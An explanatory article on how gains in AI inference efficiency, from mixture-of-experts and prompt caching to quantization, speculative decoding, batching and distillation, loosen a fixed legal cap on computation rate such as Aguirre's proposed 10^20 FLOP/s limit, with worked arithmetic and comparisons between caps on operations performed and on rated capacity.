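# How gains in AI inference efficiency loosen a fixed cap on computation rate

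## What a cap on inference computation limits

An inference cap is a legal limit on how many arithmetic operations per second a running AI system may perform, whatever the system is doing. Its appeal is that computation needs hardware, which inspectors can count, while nobody has a dependable way to measure how capable or dangerous a system is. But the cap limits only an input to capability. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer operations, so a fixed cap restrains AI systems less each year.

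### What the operations buy

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. The number of FLOPs measures an amount of work. It is easy to confuse in writing with FLOP/s, which is a rate, the number of FLOPs done per second.

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large set of learned numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers until the model does well at its task. A developer trains each model once, so a limit on training is naturally a total amount of computation, measured in FLOP. Inference, which is running the finished model to produce output, continues as long as people use the model, so a limit on it is naturally a rate of computation. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are units somewhat shorter than a word.

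A model performs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains. Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues gave this rule in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They also gave one for training, which takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token because working out the adjustments to the parameters takes roughly twice as much computation as running the model forward. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models the rule applies only to these active parameters.

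The rule undercounts computation when the text is long, because the model also compares each token with the earlier ones. A model's width is the number of values that represent each token inside it. According to Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the comparisons take as much computation as the model's feed-forward blocks when the text's length in tokens is about three times the width. For a width of 8,000, that is about 24,000 tokens. Newer designs that skip some of the comparisons increase this length.

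Take a model with 100 billion active parameters, which Cankaya considers an overestimate for the open-weight models of early 2026, those whose parameters anyone may download. Each token costs 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Under a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s the model can produce

10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹¹) = 5 × 10⁸ tokens per second,

or 500 million. A model with 10 billion active parameters could produce ten times as many under the same cap.

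### Aguirre's proposal

The figure of 10²⁰ comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should limit computation to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he asks the countries that host AI systems to impose two limits. The total computation behind any model output may not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP, and the system may not compute its outputs faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Both numbers are starting values, "adjustable as appropriate". Anything above either limit would be prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap.

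Companies would have to report systems far below the cap, from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s upward. Aguirre very roughly equates this threshold to 1,000 H100s, the NVIDIA chip that was common in AI data centres when he wrote, which puts the cap at about 100,000 H100s. His estimate is consistent with NVIDIA's specifications, which rate the chip at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second in a mode that skips zeros. The ordinary speed is half that, about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

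The cap has a fairly narrow purpose. Aguirre wants to rule out a runaway, in which AI systems design better AI systems until people can't follow or control the result, and he wants caps to keep AI from "being too powerful and operating too quickly". He concedes that computation is only a proxy for capability, and capability a proxy for risk. He thinks a cap probably won't prevent systems strong enough to cause serious disruption unless it is quite low. He would leave those systems to liability law and licensing.

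The essay's *Appendixes* define what the authorities would measure. A "compute causal graph" contains every computation that could have changed a given output, including model training and data preparation, traced back to the last point where a human significantly changed the input. Output Compute is the total computation in that graph. The Inference Compute Rate is the computation used to produce an output, divided by the time since the previous output. A developer cannot escape the cap by splitting one system into several models that feed each other, because they all belong to the same graph. The definition is less clear for a chat service that holds unrelated conversations with millions of people. On a strict reading, each conversation has its own graph and a tiny rate, but if the service is treated as one series of outputs from one cluster, it could be over the limit.

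The distinction matters because a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s may allow much more inference than the essay implies. Aguirre estimates that about 7 tokens per second keeps up with human thought, and that the original GPT-4 needed 560 trillion FLOP per token. On those figures, the cap would allow tens of thousands of streams of text at the speed of human thought. But at 2 FLOP per parameter, 560 trillion FLOP per token implies a model with 280 trillion active parameters, while the essay mentions models with up to trillions. The FLOP-per-token estimate is probably too high, perhaps by a factor of a thousand. With the 100-billion-parameter model above, the same cap would allow about 70 million streams.

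His figure for OpenAI's reasoning model o3 deserves similar caution. He suggests that o3 used perhaps 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and so would have needed about 10²⁰ FLOP/s to match the speed of competent people. A model with 100 billion active parameters would have to process at least five billion tokens per puzzle to use that much computation.

### The caveat about better algorithms

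Aguirre acknowledges, as one drawback of his scheme, that better algorithms could in time make a lower limit necessary, which his plan would let an international agency set. They could also make the amount of computation "largely irrelevant", in which case regulators would have to judge systems by their risks or capabilities instead. A footnote to the chapter cites image recognition, where the computation needed for a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same held for the most capable systems, he writes, a computation limit "would not be a useful one for very long".

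The figure of about 2.5 per year matches Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), who report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that from 2012 to 2022 the computation needed for 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of labelling photographs, halved every nine months (2^(12/9) ≈ 2.5). Their figure comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, and is quite uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to yearly factors from 8 down to 1.4.

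The 2.5 figure is also an estimate about training photo classifiers. It shows that the problem is real, but to estimate how fast Aguirre's inference cap would loosen, a regulator would need the corresponding figure for running language models and agents.

The argument also applies to other limits stated in terms of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a figure under which the operations needed to train a model to a given capability fall to a third each year. The size of chip cluster that inspectors must watch then also shrinks to a third each year, until they would have to watch ordinary consumer computers. The paper adds that progress can be uneven, citing an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design on which today's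 language models rest, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress in one step.

The limits in MIRI's treaty apply to training. Its drafters consider controls on inference more invasive, and think governments would need them if a system already existed that could do catastrophic harm merely by running.

### Operations performed and rated capacity

In law, "10²⁰ FLOP/s" can mean either the operations a system actually performs each second or its rated capacity, which is the number its hardware could perform at full speed. The 2023 US executive order on AI, now rescinded (*EO 14110*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), used both kinds of measure. It set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ training operations for models and a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ operations per second for data centres. The data-centre figure is the same as Aguirre's,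 but it applied to capacity and triggered a report, whereas his would trigger a ban. MIRI's *Summary* of its treaty also uses both kinds of measure, prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and covering any cluster with the capacity of 16 H100s.

Aguirre's definition counts operations performed. But for a single model running at a steady rate, the *Appendixes* approximate the Inference Compute Rate by the "total speed of computation cluster". If inspectors take that speed from the chips' specifications, they are using rated capacity rather than the operations performed.

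The gap between the two can be very large. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, explains why with a small model of a single chip. To produce the next token for a batch of users, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory and must do the arithmetic. It can do both at once, so the time taken is the longer of the two:

time per token = max( p × N ÷ B, 2 × N × b ÷ R )

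N is the number of parameters, p the number of bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth in bytes per second, b the number of requests served together, and R the rated speed in FLOP/s.

An H100's memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so reading the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, takes about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one request takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip serving a single user therefore performs about 0.3% of its rated operations and spends the rest of the time waiting for memory. It reaches full speed only when it serves about 300 requests together, because it can then use one reading of the parameters for all of them. Real services fall between these extremes. Erdil uses 15% of rated speed as an illustrative case. At that rate, a cluster rated at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would produce 75 million tokens per second from the 100-billion-parameter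 model, compared with 500 million at full use.

So the same technical advance can loosen one kind of cap and leave the other alone:

- Suppose a provider learns to serve more requests together and goes from 15% to 60% of rated speed. Under a cap on rated capacity it has quadrupled its output without touching the limit. Under a cap on operations performed it has gained no room, because every extra operation counts.
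- Suppose engineers cut the arithmetic per token while memory is still the bottleneck. A cap on operations performed now allows more tokens. A cap on rated capacity doesn't, because the chip is no faster than before.
- A smaller model of equal quality needs less arithmetic and less reading from memory, and so loosens both.

A legal limit on computation rate also has to be defined for a particular number format, because a chip's rated speed depends on the format. NVIDIA rates the H100 twice as fast for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. Aguirre proposes standardising on 16-bit operations and working out conversion factors for other formats.

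A regulator would probably find rated capacity easier to check than operations performed, because it requires only a count of the chips and their specifications, not a record of what ran. Cankaya shows that checking operations performed is partly feasible. An auditor who knows the hardware, the software, the model and the number of requests in each batch can usually recompute a sample of a provider's work and match it to the last bit.

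### The effective cap

To say how much a fixed cap has loosened, one can restate it in the technology of the year it was set. The effective cap is the rate of computation that would have been needed in that year to produce what the legal limit allows now:

C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ

C₀ is the cap written in the law, t is the number of years since the law took effect, and g is the loosening rate, the factor by which useful output per FLOP, at a fixed quality, grows each year. If g is 1, the cap doesn't loosen, and if g is 3, the same output takes a third as many operations after one year.

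Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that g is 2 and C₀ is 10²⁰ FLOP/s. After three years the effective cap is 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A model with 12.5 billion active parameters might by then do work that once took one with 100 billion, so the unchanged limit would allow 4 billion tokens of that quality per second, up from 500 million. Matching that output in the year the law passed would have taken about 800,000 H100s.

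Cheaper chips do not count toward g. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the number of operations a given sum of money buys from the performance a given number of operations yields, and a cap in FLOP/s already fixes the number of operations. If the cap is on rated capacity, the formula needs one more factor, the share of rated speed in use now divided by the share in use at the start. Because use cannot exceed 100% of rated speed, a provider that begins at 15% can gain at most 6.7-fold from this factor, while no comparable limit on g is known.

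The formula also assumes that the old technology could have done the work, given enough chips. If no amount of computation could have done a task in the first year, the effective cap for that task cannot be calculated.

Differences in g compound quickly. Over three years, gains at the slow end of Erdil and Besiroglu's interval for image recognition would multiply what a fixed cap allows by about 2.7, and gains at the fast end would multiply it by 512.

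## How the same computation comes to deliver more output

Some efficiency techniques reduce the operations needed for each answer, which loosens any cap stated in computation. Others keep the chips busier without reducing the operations, which helps only under a cap on rated capacity. Speculative decoding performs extra operations to save time, so a provider at a cap on operations performed would be better off without it.

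For short texts, the computation behind one answer is roughly

FLOP per answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed.

Engineers can shrink either factor. On long texts, they can also reduce the computation needed to compare each token with the earlier ones, which this formula leaves out.

### Mixture-of-experts

An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its parameters to process each token. Most of these parameters are in the feed-forward blocks, one in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each of these blocks with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router. For each token, the router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The other experts do no work for that token, so the model's total parameters can far outnumber its active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token.

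*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes an open-weight model of this kind with 552 billion parameters in 40 layers. The model also has a lookup table with another 196 billion parameters, which takes very little arithmetic to use. Each layer has 384 experts, of which the router picks six for each token, plus one expert that always runs. The dimensions in the report imply that the experts hold about 545 billion of the 552 billion parameters, and that the seven used in each layer total only about 10 billion across all 40 layers. Including attention and the other parts that always run, 16 billion parameters are active when the model writes, so each token takes 3.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. A dense model with 552 billion parameters would need 1.1 × 10¹² FLOP per token, about 34 times as much.

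That factor overstates the gain, because a dense model of the same total size would usually be better, so a fairer comparison is between models of equal quality. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion, on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model performed about as well as the dense one, with a slight edge, and used about a seventh of the computation. Dividing its active parameters by its total would have given a twentieth. Tian and colleagues also found, from more than 300 smaller training runs, that the advantage grows as a smaller share of the experts runs and as the training budget rises. At equal quality, the factor for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could therefore be more than seven, but it is probably well below 34.

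A dense model would usually be better than a mixture-of-experts model of equal total size, but it takes far more computation to train on the same data. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) held both total size and training computation equal, which let the mixture-of-experts models train on more tokens. At 1.1 billion total parameters, the models with two and four experts outperformed the dense one and needed 36% and 61% fewer FLOP per token to run, respectively. These models are small and have few experts, so the result may not hold for a model with hundreds of experts.

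The technique has limits. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) reviews earlier work in which adding experts helped a lot with memorised facts, but gains on complex reasoning tended to level off. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when developers repeat training data, which could matter more as fresh text runs short. Very weak models may not benefit at all. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) compared what open-weight models cost to run on a science test and found that dense models were still cheapest at the lowest scores. They suspect that an expert needs a certain minimum size to be useful. They also warn that the mixture-of-experts models in their data are often newer and better in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect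 of the design.

DeepSeek's models show how far active parameters can fall between two releases. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Pro model with 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters. V4.1-Flash has about a third of each. Before the final stages of training, V4.1-Flash scores slightly higher than Pro on a broad knowledge test (74.1 against 73.5) and on writing short programs (79.4 against 76.8), but much lower on a test of factual recall (42.3 against 55.2). DeepSeek credits better training data as well as the design. How much the cap loosens depends on whether the task needs reasoning or recall.

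A cap on operations performed loosens directly, since the idle experts perform no operations. A cap on rated capacity loosens too, but the full gain requires many users. Different requests in a batch use different experts, so the chips must read far more than the active parameters from memory. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) illustrates this with DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model with 37 billion active parameters. A large batch may need nearly all of its 671 billion parameters. In Erdil's model of a chip, a dense model on H100s reaches full speed with a batch of about 300 requests. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, so by the same reasoning it needs more than 5,000 requests.

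### Reusing text the model has already processed

When a language model processes a token, each attention layer produces numbers needed to process later tokens. The system stores them in memory, in the key-value cache. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire text for every new token. For a 1,000-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt, it would process about 1.5 million tokens instead of 2,000. But the rule of 2 FLOP per parameter per token already assumes this cache, so caching gives providers no new room under a cap.

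The newer saving comes from keeping the cache after a request ends. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long instruction or the earlier turns of a conversation. An AI agent, which works through a task by calling tools, sends its whole history back to the model after each call. If the cache for the repeated opening text is still stored, the model only has to process what follows it.

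In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for one day of its own service. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reports that users sent 608 billion input tokens, of which the cache supplied 342 billion (56%), and that the model wrote 168 billion tokens. The model therefore processed 434 billion tokens instead of 776 billion. If every token takes the same amount of computation, the cache let the service handle 1.8 times as many tokens with the same number of operations.

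Stored text takes up memory, which limits how much a provider can keep. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the main part of the cache takes 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in DeepSeek's first model. A text of a million tokens therefore needs 0.9 gigabytes instead of about 390, which would fill the memory of nearly five H100s. DeepSeek can now keep this part of the cache for at least 72 hours. A new text can still reuse the cache only up to the point where it first differs from the stored text, because the numbers stored for each token depend on the tokens before it.

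Caching replaces arithmetic with storage. Neither kind of cap counts storage, so caching loosens both. The gain under a cap on rated capacity may be smaller than the reduction in operations suggests, because the chip does the remaining work less efficiently. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, profiled the same step of a model on an H100 with and without a cached prompt. The chip's activity reading was about 97% when the model processed the whole prompt and about 9% when it processed only the last few tokens.

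### Cheaper attention

Attention is the part of the model that compares each token with the earlier ones. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, estimates the operations per token during inference as

2 × (active parameters − embedding parameters) + 4 × L × H × Q × S,

where L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, Q the size of a head and S the length of the text in tokens. Embedding parameters only convert tokens into numbers and need almost no arithmetic.

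Qwen3-32B, for example, is a dense open-weight model with 64 layers and 64 heads of size 128. Its parameter term is about 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and its attention term is about 2.1 million FLOP for each token of text, so the two are equal at around 30,000 tokens. At a million tokens, the same design would need 33 times as much arithmetic for attention as for the parameters.

Sparse attention avoids most of this by attending to only a few earlier tokens. In V4.1-Flash, a small component called an indexer roughly scores the earlier positions and picks 512 of them. Attention then covers those and the 128 most recent tokens. The indexer's scan of the text also takes computation, so most layers reuse an earlier layer's choice, and only four of the 40 layers scan everything. DeepSeek reports that lengthening the text from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the operations for each new token by only a quarter.

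The same model also skips half of its layers for most of the prompt. The lower 20 layers produce the information about the prompt that the upper 20 will later use, so a prompt token uses 8 billion active parameters instead of 16 billion. This nearly halves the computation needed to read new text, which is especially useful for agents because they read much more than they write.

*DeepSeek-V4* reports that, at a context length of a million tokens, the Pro model needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor, V3.2. But that figure is in "equivalent" 8-bit operations, and the chart for V4.1-Flash likewise counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. Some of the reported saving may therefore come from shorter numbers rather than fewer operations, so DeepSeek's measure of attention savings isn't quite the one a regulator would want.

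More efficient attention loosens both kinds of cap, because it reduces the arithmetic and how much cache the chip has to read. It makes little difference on short texts. Sparse attention is also an approximation, so the model can miss something in a passage that the indexer didn't pick.

### Shorter reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each token in those steps takes as much computation as a token in the answer. A model that reaches the same answer in half the tokens needs about half the operations, so it can produce about twice as many answers under either kind of cap.

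Developers can train a single model to reason briefly or at length on request. DeepSeek gave V4.1-Flash an effort setting from 1 to 100. During training, DeepSeek reduced the model's reward in proportion to the length of its reasoning, and the penalty per token shrank exponentially as the effort setting rose. DeepSeek sells three of these settings, 50, 75 and 100.

Only part of this is efficiency that loosens a cap. If the model at low effort gives a worse answer, the user gets less output from less computation, and g stays the same. It rises only if a newer model needs fewer tokens for an answer of the same quality.

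Developers also make the opposite trade. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the Flash version, with 13 billion active parameters, roughly matches the 49-billion Pro version on reasoning tasks when allowed to reason for longer. On short texts, Flash could write up to 3.8 times as many tokens as Pro without using more operations. Gundlach and colleagues similarly warn that token prices can be misleading, since a reasoning model with cheap tokens may write so many that it costs more to run. A regulator who measured g per token would also miss differences in how many tokens models need for the same task.

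### Quantization

Developers usually train models with 16-bit parameters. Quantization stores them in 8 or 4 bits, and sometimes also does the multiplication in the shorter format. The number of multiplications stays the same, but the chip can do more of them per second and has less to read from memory.

NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. The software takes the parameters in blocks of 16 and chooses a scale for each block that fits its largest value within this range. It divides each parameter by the scale and rounds the result to the nearest permitted value. It also stores each block's scale in 8 bits, which brings the total to about 4.5 bits per parameter. Rounding is coarsest at the top of the range, where a scaled value of 5 has to become 4 or 6. *Four Over Six* (2025) traces most of the format's loss of quality to these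 large values.

The gain in speed depends on the chip. *ReSET* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's B200, a successor to the H100, does up to 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 4-bit format NVFP4, about four times its 16-bit speed. But a chip reaches this speed only if both numbers in each multiplication have 4 bits. DeepSeek-V4 stores its experts in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit numbers, which existing chips do no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. Storing the experts in 4 bits still saves memory and the time spent reading them.

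Careless quantization noticeably harms a model, but developers have become good at limiting the damage. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that converting a model straight to 4 bits caused a loss of quality too large to ignore. Its developers kept the last ten layers of one 4-bit version at 8 bits, and trained the NVFP4 version to imitate the original model. After these changes, they saw only a marginal loss. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) used the same kind of training to bring several NVIDIA models back to nearly their 16-bit accuracy.

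The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a more sensitive measure, comparing the probabilities that the 4-bit and 16-bit versions assign to each possible next token. Over 2.1 million tokens of agents' work, the average divergence was between 0.029 and 0.032, depending on the recipe, where 0 would mean identical predictions. In the 4-bit version, only the experts were in 4 bits, and attention stayed in 16. So a "4-bit model" is often a mixture of precisions, and its overall speed-up is smaller than the chip's specifications suggest.

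Small differences may matter more when a model reasons at length because, as *ReSET* points out, errors can accumulate from step to step. A test with short answers could miss this effect.

Quantization can't keep producing gains for long, because there are few bits left to remove. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 4 cuts storage to about a quarter. Even if a model worked with one bit per parameter, storage would shrink by only another factor of four.

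Quantization doesn't loosen a cap on operations performed if the law counts every operation equally. But if Aguirre's conversion factors between formats were based on speed, as DeepSeek's are in its charts, a provider that moved from 16 bits to 4 could perform four times as many operations under the same limit. Quantization also loosens a cap on rated capacity if the rating is in 16-bit operations, because such a rating doesn't count the extra speed of shorter formats. Rating chips in the format actually in use removes that advantage, but quantization still saves memory. A chip that serves one user can read parameters a quarter of the size, and so generate tokens, almost four times as fast.

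### Speculative decoding

A model normally generates one token at a time, so a chip serving few users spends most of its time waiting for memory. Speculative decoding uses the spare arithmetic capacity. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the method, and providers still use variants of it.

A small, fast model first drafts the next k tokens. The large model then processes all of them in one pass, computing its own probabilities at each position. The software checks the draft in order and keeps each token to which the large model gives at least as high a probability as the small one did. If the small model gave a token a probability of 50% and the large one 30%, the software keeps it with a probability of 30/50, or 60%. At the first rejection, the software discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the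 rejected token from a corrected version of the large model's probabilities. If it keeps the whole draft, the large model adds one more token. Leviathan and colleagues proved that the output follows exactly the same probabilities as text generated by the large model alone, so the method does not reduce quality.

To find the average gain, suppose that each drafted token passes with the same probability a, independently of the others. Every check yields at least one token. It yields a second if the first drafted token passes, which has probability a, and a third if the first two pass, which has probability a². The expected number of tokens per check is therefore

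1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a).

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is about 3.4. If a check takes no longer than an ordinary step and drafting takes no time, the model generates text about 3.4 times as fast. In practice, Leviathan and colleagues measured speed-ups of two to three times on an 11-billion-parameter model for translation and summarisation.

However, the large model performs about 1.5 times as many operations per token as it does when writing one token at a time, because each check processes k + 1 positions, in this case five, and keeps 3.4 tokens on average (5 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 1.5). A draft model a hundredth of the size adds less than 1% to the total.

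An acceptance rate of 0.8 may also be optimistic. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured an average of 0.54 with a draft model of one billion parameters and a large model of seven billion. The rate was highest for chat, at 0.57, and lowest for mathematics, at 0.52. With a = 0.54 and k = 4, a check yields only 2.1 tokens, and the large model performs 2.4 times the usual operations per token. A draft component trained alongside the large model can achieve a higher acceptance rate.

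The method depends on idle capacity, so it works best with few users. *Exstill* (2026) explains that checking several tokens for one user takes little more time than writing one, but the extra time grows as users join. It grows further for a mixture-of-experts model, where each drafted token may need experts that the chip would not otherwise have to read. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports the same pattern in tests for the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis. Drafting helped when each user got fast output, but was a net loss when very large batches had already used up the spare arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek's newer software estimates how likely each drafted token is to pass and checks fewer of them when the system is busy.

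Speculative decoding therefore loosens a cap on rated capacity, but only for services that leave their chips partly idle. It doesn't loosen a cap on operations performed. At an acceptance rate of 0.8, a provider already at that cap would get about a third less output by using the method, so it would have reason to use it only for customers who need speed. But a system well below the cap could use it to generate output two or three times as fast, and speed is one of Aguirre's concerns.

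### Serving software and utilisation

The remaining gains come from the software that shares chips among users. Engineers measure these gains by utilisation, the number of useful operations a chip performs each second divided by its rated speed.

Utilisation is much higher when a model reads a prompt than when it writes a reply. The model can process all of a prompt's tokens at once, so it uses each parameter many times for each load from memory, but it has to write the reply one token at a time. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (2026) measured the balance point between an H100's arithmetic and memory at about 316 operations per byte. Writing for a single user involves about ten operations per byte. Siavashi and colleagues found that the main matrix multiplications averaged 92% on the chip's activity counter while reading prompts and 9.4% while writing for one to eight users.

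Even these readings can overstate the chip's useful work. An H100 multiplies 16-bit matrices in blocks of 64 rows, and each user who is waiting for a token fills one row. With one user, the other 63 rows hold filler. Siavashi and colleagues estimate that with one to eight users the counter overstates useful work by a factor of 8 to 64. A law that caps operations performed would have to specify whether operations on filler count. If they do, a provider can fill the empty rows with more users without using up any more of the cap, so batching loosens this cap as well.

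Batching is the most important of the software techniques. Older software collected a group of requests and waited for the longest to finish before starting the next group. Continuous batching lets a new request join as soon as another ends. The gain can be very large for a badly run system. *An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) compared continuous batching with handling requests one after another on an H100. One audio model went from 53 tokens per second to 5,695, and its utilisation rose from 0.1% to 10%. Few commercial services are likely to have started from such a low base.

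Memory limits batch size because each request needs its own cache. PagedAttention, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes, divides the cache into small pages that can go anywhere in memory. This wastes less space, so more requests fit.

Larger batches don't always help as much as the simple model of a chip predicts, because each request must also read its own cache. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives the example of a batch of 64 on an H20, a chip with much less arithmetic capacity than the H100. Even with 80% of the memory bandwidth in use, arithmetic utilisation is only 12%.

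Reading prompts and writing output also interfere with each other. A long prompt delays everyone waiting for the next token. Many large services therefore read prompts on one set of chips and write on another. LMSYS, the group behind the open-source serving program SGLang, did this with DeepSeek-V3 on 96 H100s. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that each eight-chip machine handled 52,300 input tokens per second when reading prompts, or 22,300 output tokens per second when writing. Writing was five times as fast as with a simpler arrangement, largely because spreading the experts over more chips left room for batches four times as large.

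At 2 FLOP per token for each of the 37 billion active parameters, these speeds correspond to about 24% of the rated 8-bit speed for reading and 10% for writing. Utilisation was lower in DeepSeek's own service on the day DeepSeek described. Analytics Vidhya reports 73,700 input tokens per second per machine, including cached tokens, and 14,800 output tokens. Excluding cached tokens, utilisation was about 15% for reading and 7% for writing. Unlike a benchmark, a live service has to handle uneven demand.

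Reading prompts and writing output on separate sets of chips suits only large operators, because each set must hold a complete copy of the model. *ExpertPlex* (2026) cites a DeepSeek-V3 installation with 32 chips for reading and 320 for writing, which can grow or shrink only by hundreds of chips at a time. Operators can instead use the arithmetic capacity left idle during writing to process pieces of other users' prompts. *ConfluxServe* (2026) tried this with a 14-billion-parameter model on one H100. Utilisation rose from about 16% to 75% if users would accept 50 milliseconds between tokens, and to 90% if they would accept 100.

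Software can improve quickly after a model's release. Shan and colleagues tracked DeepSeek-V4-Pro on B200 chips for about six weeks. At a fixed speed per user, output per megawatt rose from 300,000 tokens per second to nearly 500,000, with no change in hardware. On an AMD chip, output rose more than a hundredfold in a month, but only because the model had barely worked there at first.

*Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) gives 33 to 40% as the best reported utilisation for writing in large batches, a figure from 2023. A service that writes at 10% utilisation today could gain about fourfold before reaching that level. Utilisation for reading prompts could rise from 24% to perhaps 90%, also about fourfold.

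A cap on rated capacity would also influence which chips companies buy. NVIDIA rates the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a sixth of the H100's figure, but its memory is fast for a chip with so little computing power. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 5,700 output tokens per second from an H20 machine running DeepSeek-R1, which has the same size and design as V3. If the machine has eight chips, it ran at 18% utilisation and produced 1.7 times as many tokens per unit of rated speed as the H100 machines, even though its prompts were twice as long. Under such a cap, companies could get more output without improving their models, by switching to chips with less computing power and faster memory.

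### Effects on the two kinds of cap

The table assumes that the law counts each useful operation once, whatever its number format, and states rated capacity in 16-bit operations.

| Technique | Cap on operations performed | Cap on rated capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Loosens | Loosens, but fully only with thousands of simultaneous requests |
| Reusing processed text | Loosens where requests share an opening | Loosens, probably by somewhat less |
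| Cheaper attention | Loosens for long texts | Loosens for long texts |
| Shorter reasoning for the same answer | Loosens | Loosens |
| Quantization | No effect | Loosens, by up to about four times from 16 to 4 bits |
| Speculative decoding | Uses up the cap faster, at about 1.5 times the operations per token | Loosens when chips are partly idle |
| Batching and memory management | No effect | Loosens until chips are fully busy |
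| Splitting or mixing prompt reading and writing | No effect | Loosens until chips are fully busy |

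## Small distilled models that match larger predecessors

A smaller model that does the same work as a larger one loosens both kinds of cap. Developers make such models partly by distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. They also train small models on far more text than would make sense if only training computation mattered. Both methods use computation during training, which an inference cap doesn't limit, to save computation each time someone uses the model.

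### How distillation works

In ordinary training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a passage. Its loss, the number that training is designed to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The text supplies only one right answer at each position.

Distillation replaces that single answer with the probabilities of a larger model, the teacher. The developer runs both models on the same text and adjusts the smaller one, the student, to reduce

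loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a),

where p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give a more general form, which can mix in the ordinary loss or flatten both sets of probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for more. In their experiments, the plain version above did about as well as any.

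Suppose the text reads "she poured the coffee into the cup", and for the last word the teacher gives "cup" 50%, "mug" 40% and "sink" 10%. One student gives the same probabilities, and another swaps those for "mug" and "sink". Under ordinary training both have a loss of 0.69, because both gave "cup" 50%. The distillation loss is 0.94 for the first student and 1.36 for the second. A student training on raw text would need to see more sentences about coffee to learn that "mug" is more likely than "sink".

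Researchers don't agree on why distillation works as well as it does. *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation*, a 2026 paper, credits the relationships between competing tokens. Its method gives the student only the teacher's ranking of those tokens, since a much smaller model may be unable to reproduce the exact probabilities. Busbridge and colleagues list other explanations, including that a teacher's probabilities are less noisy than raw text.

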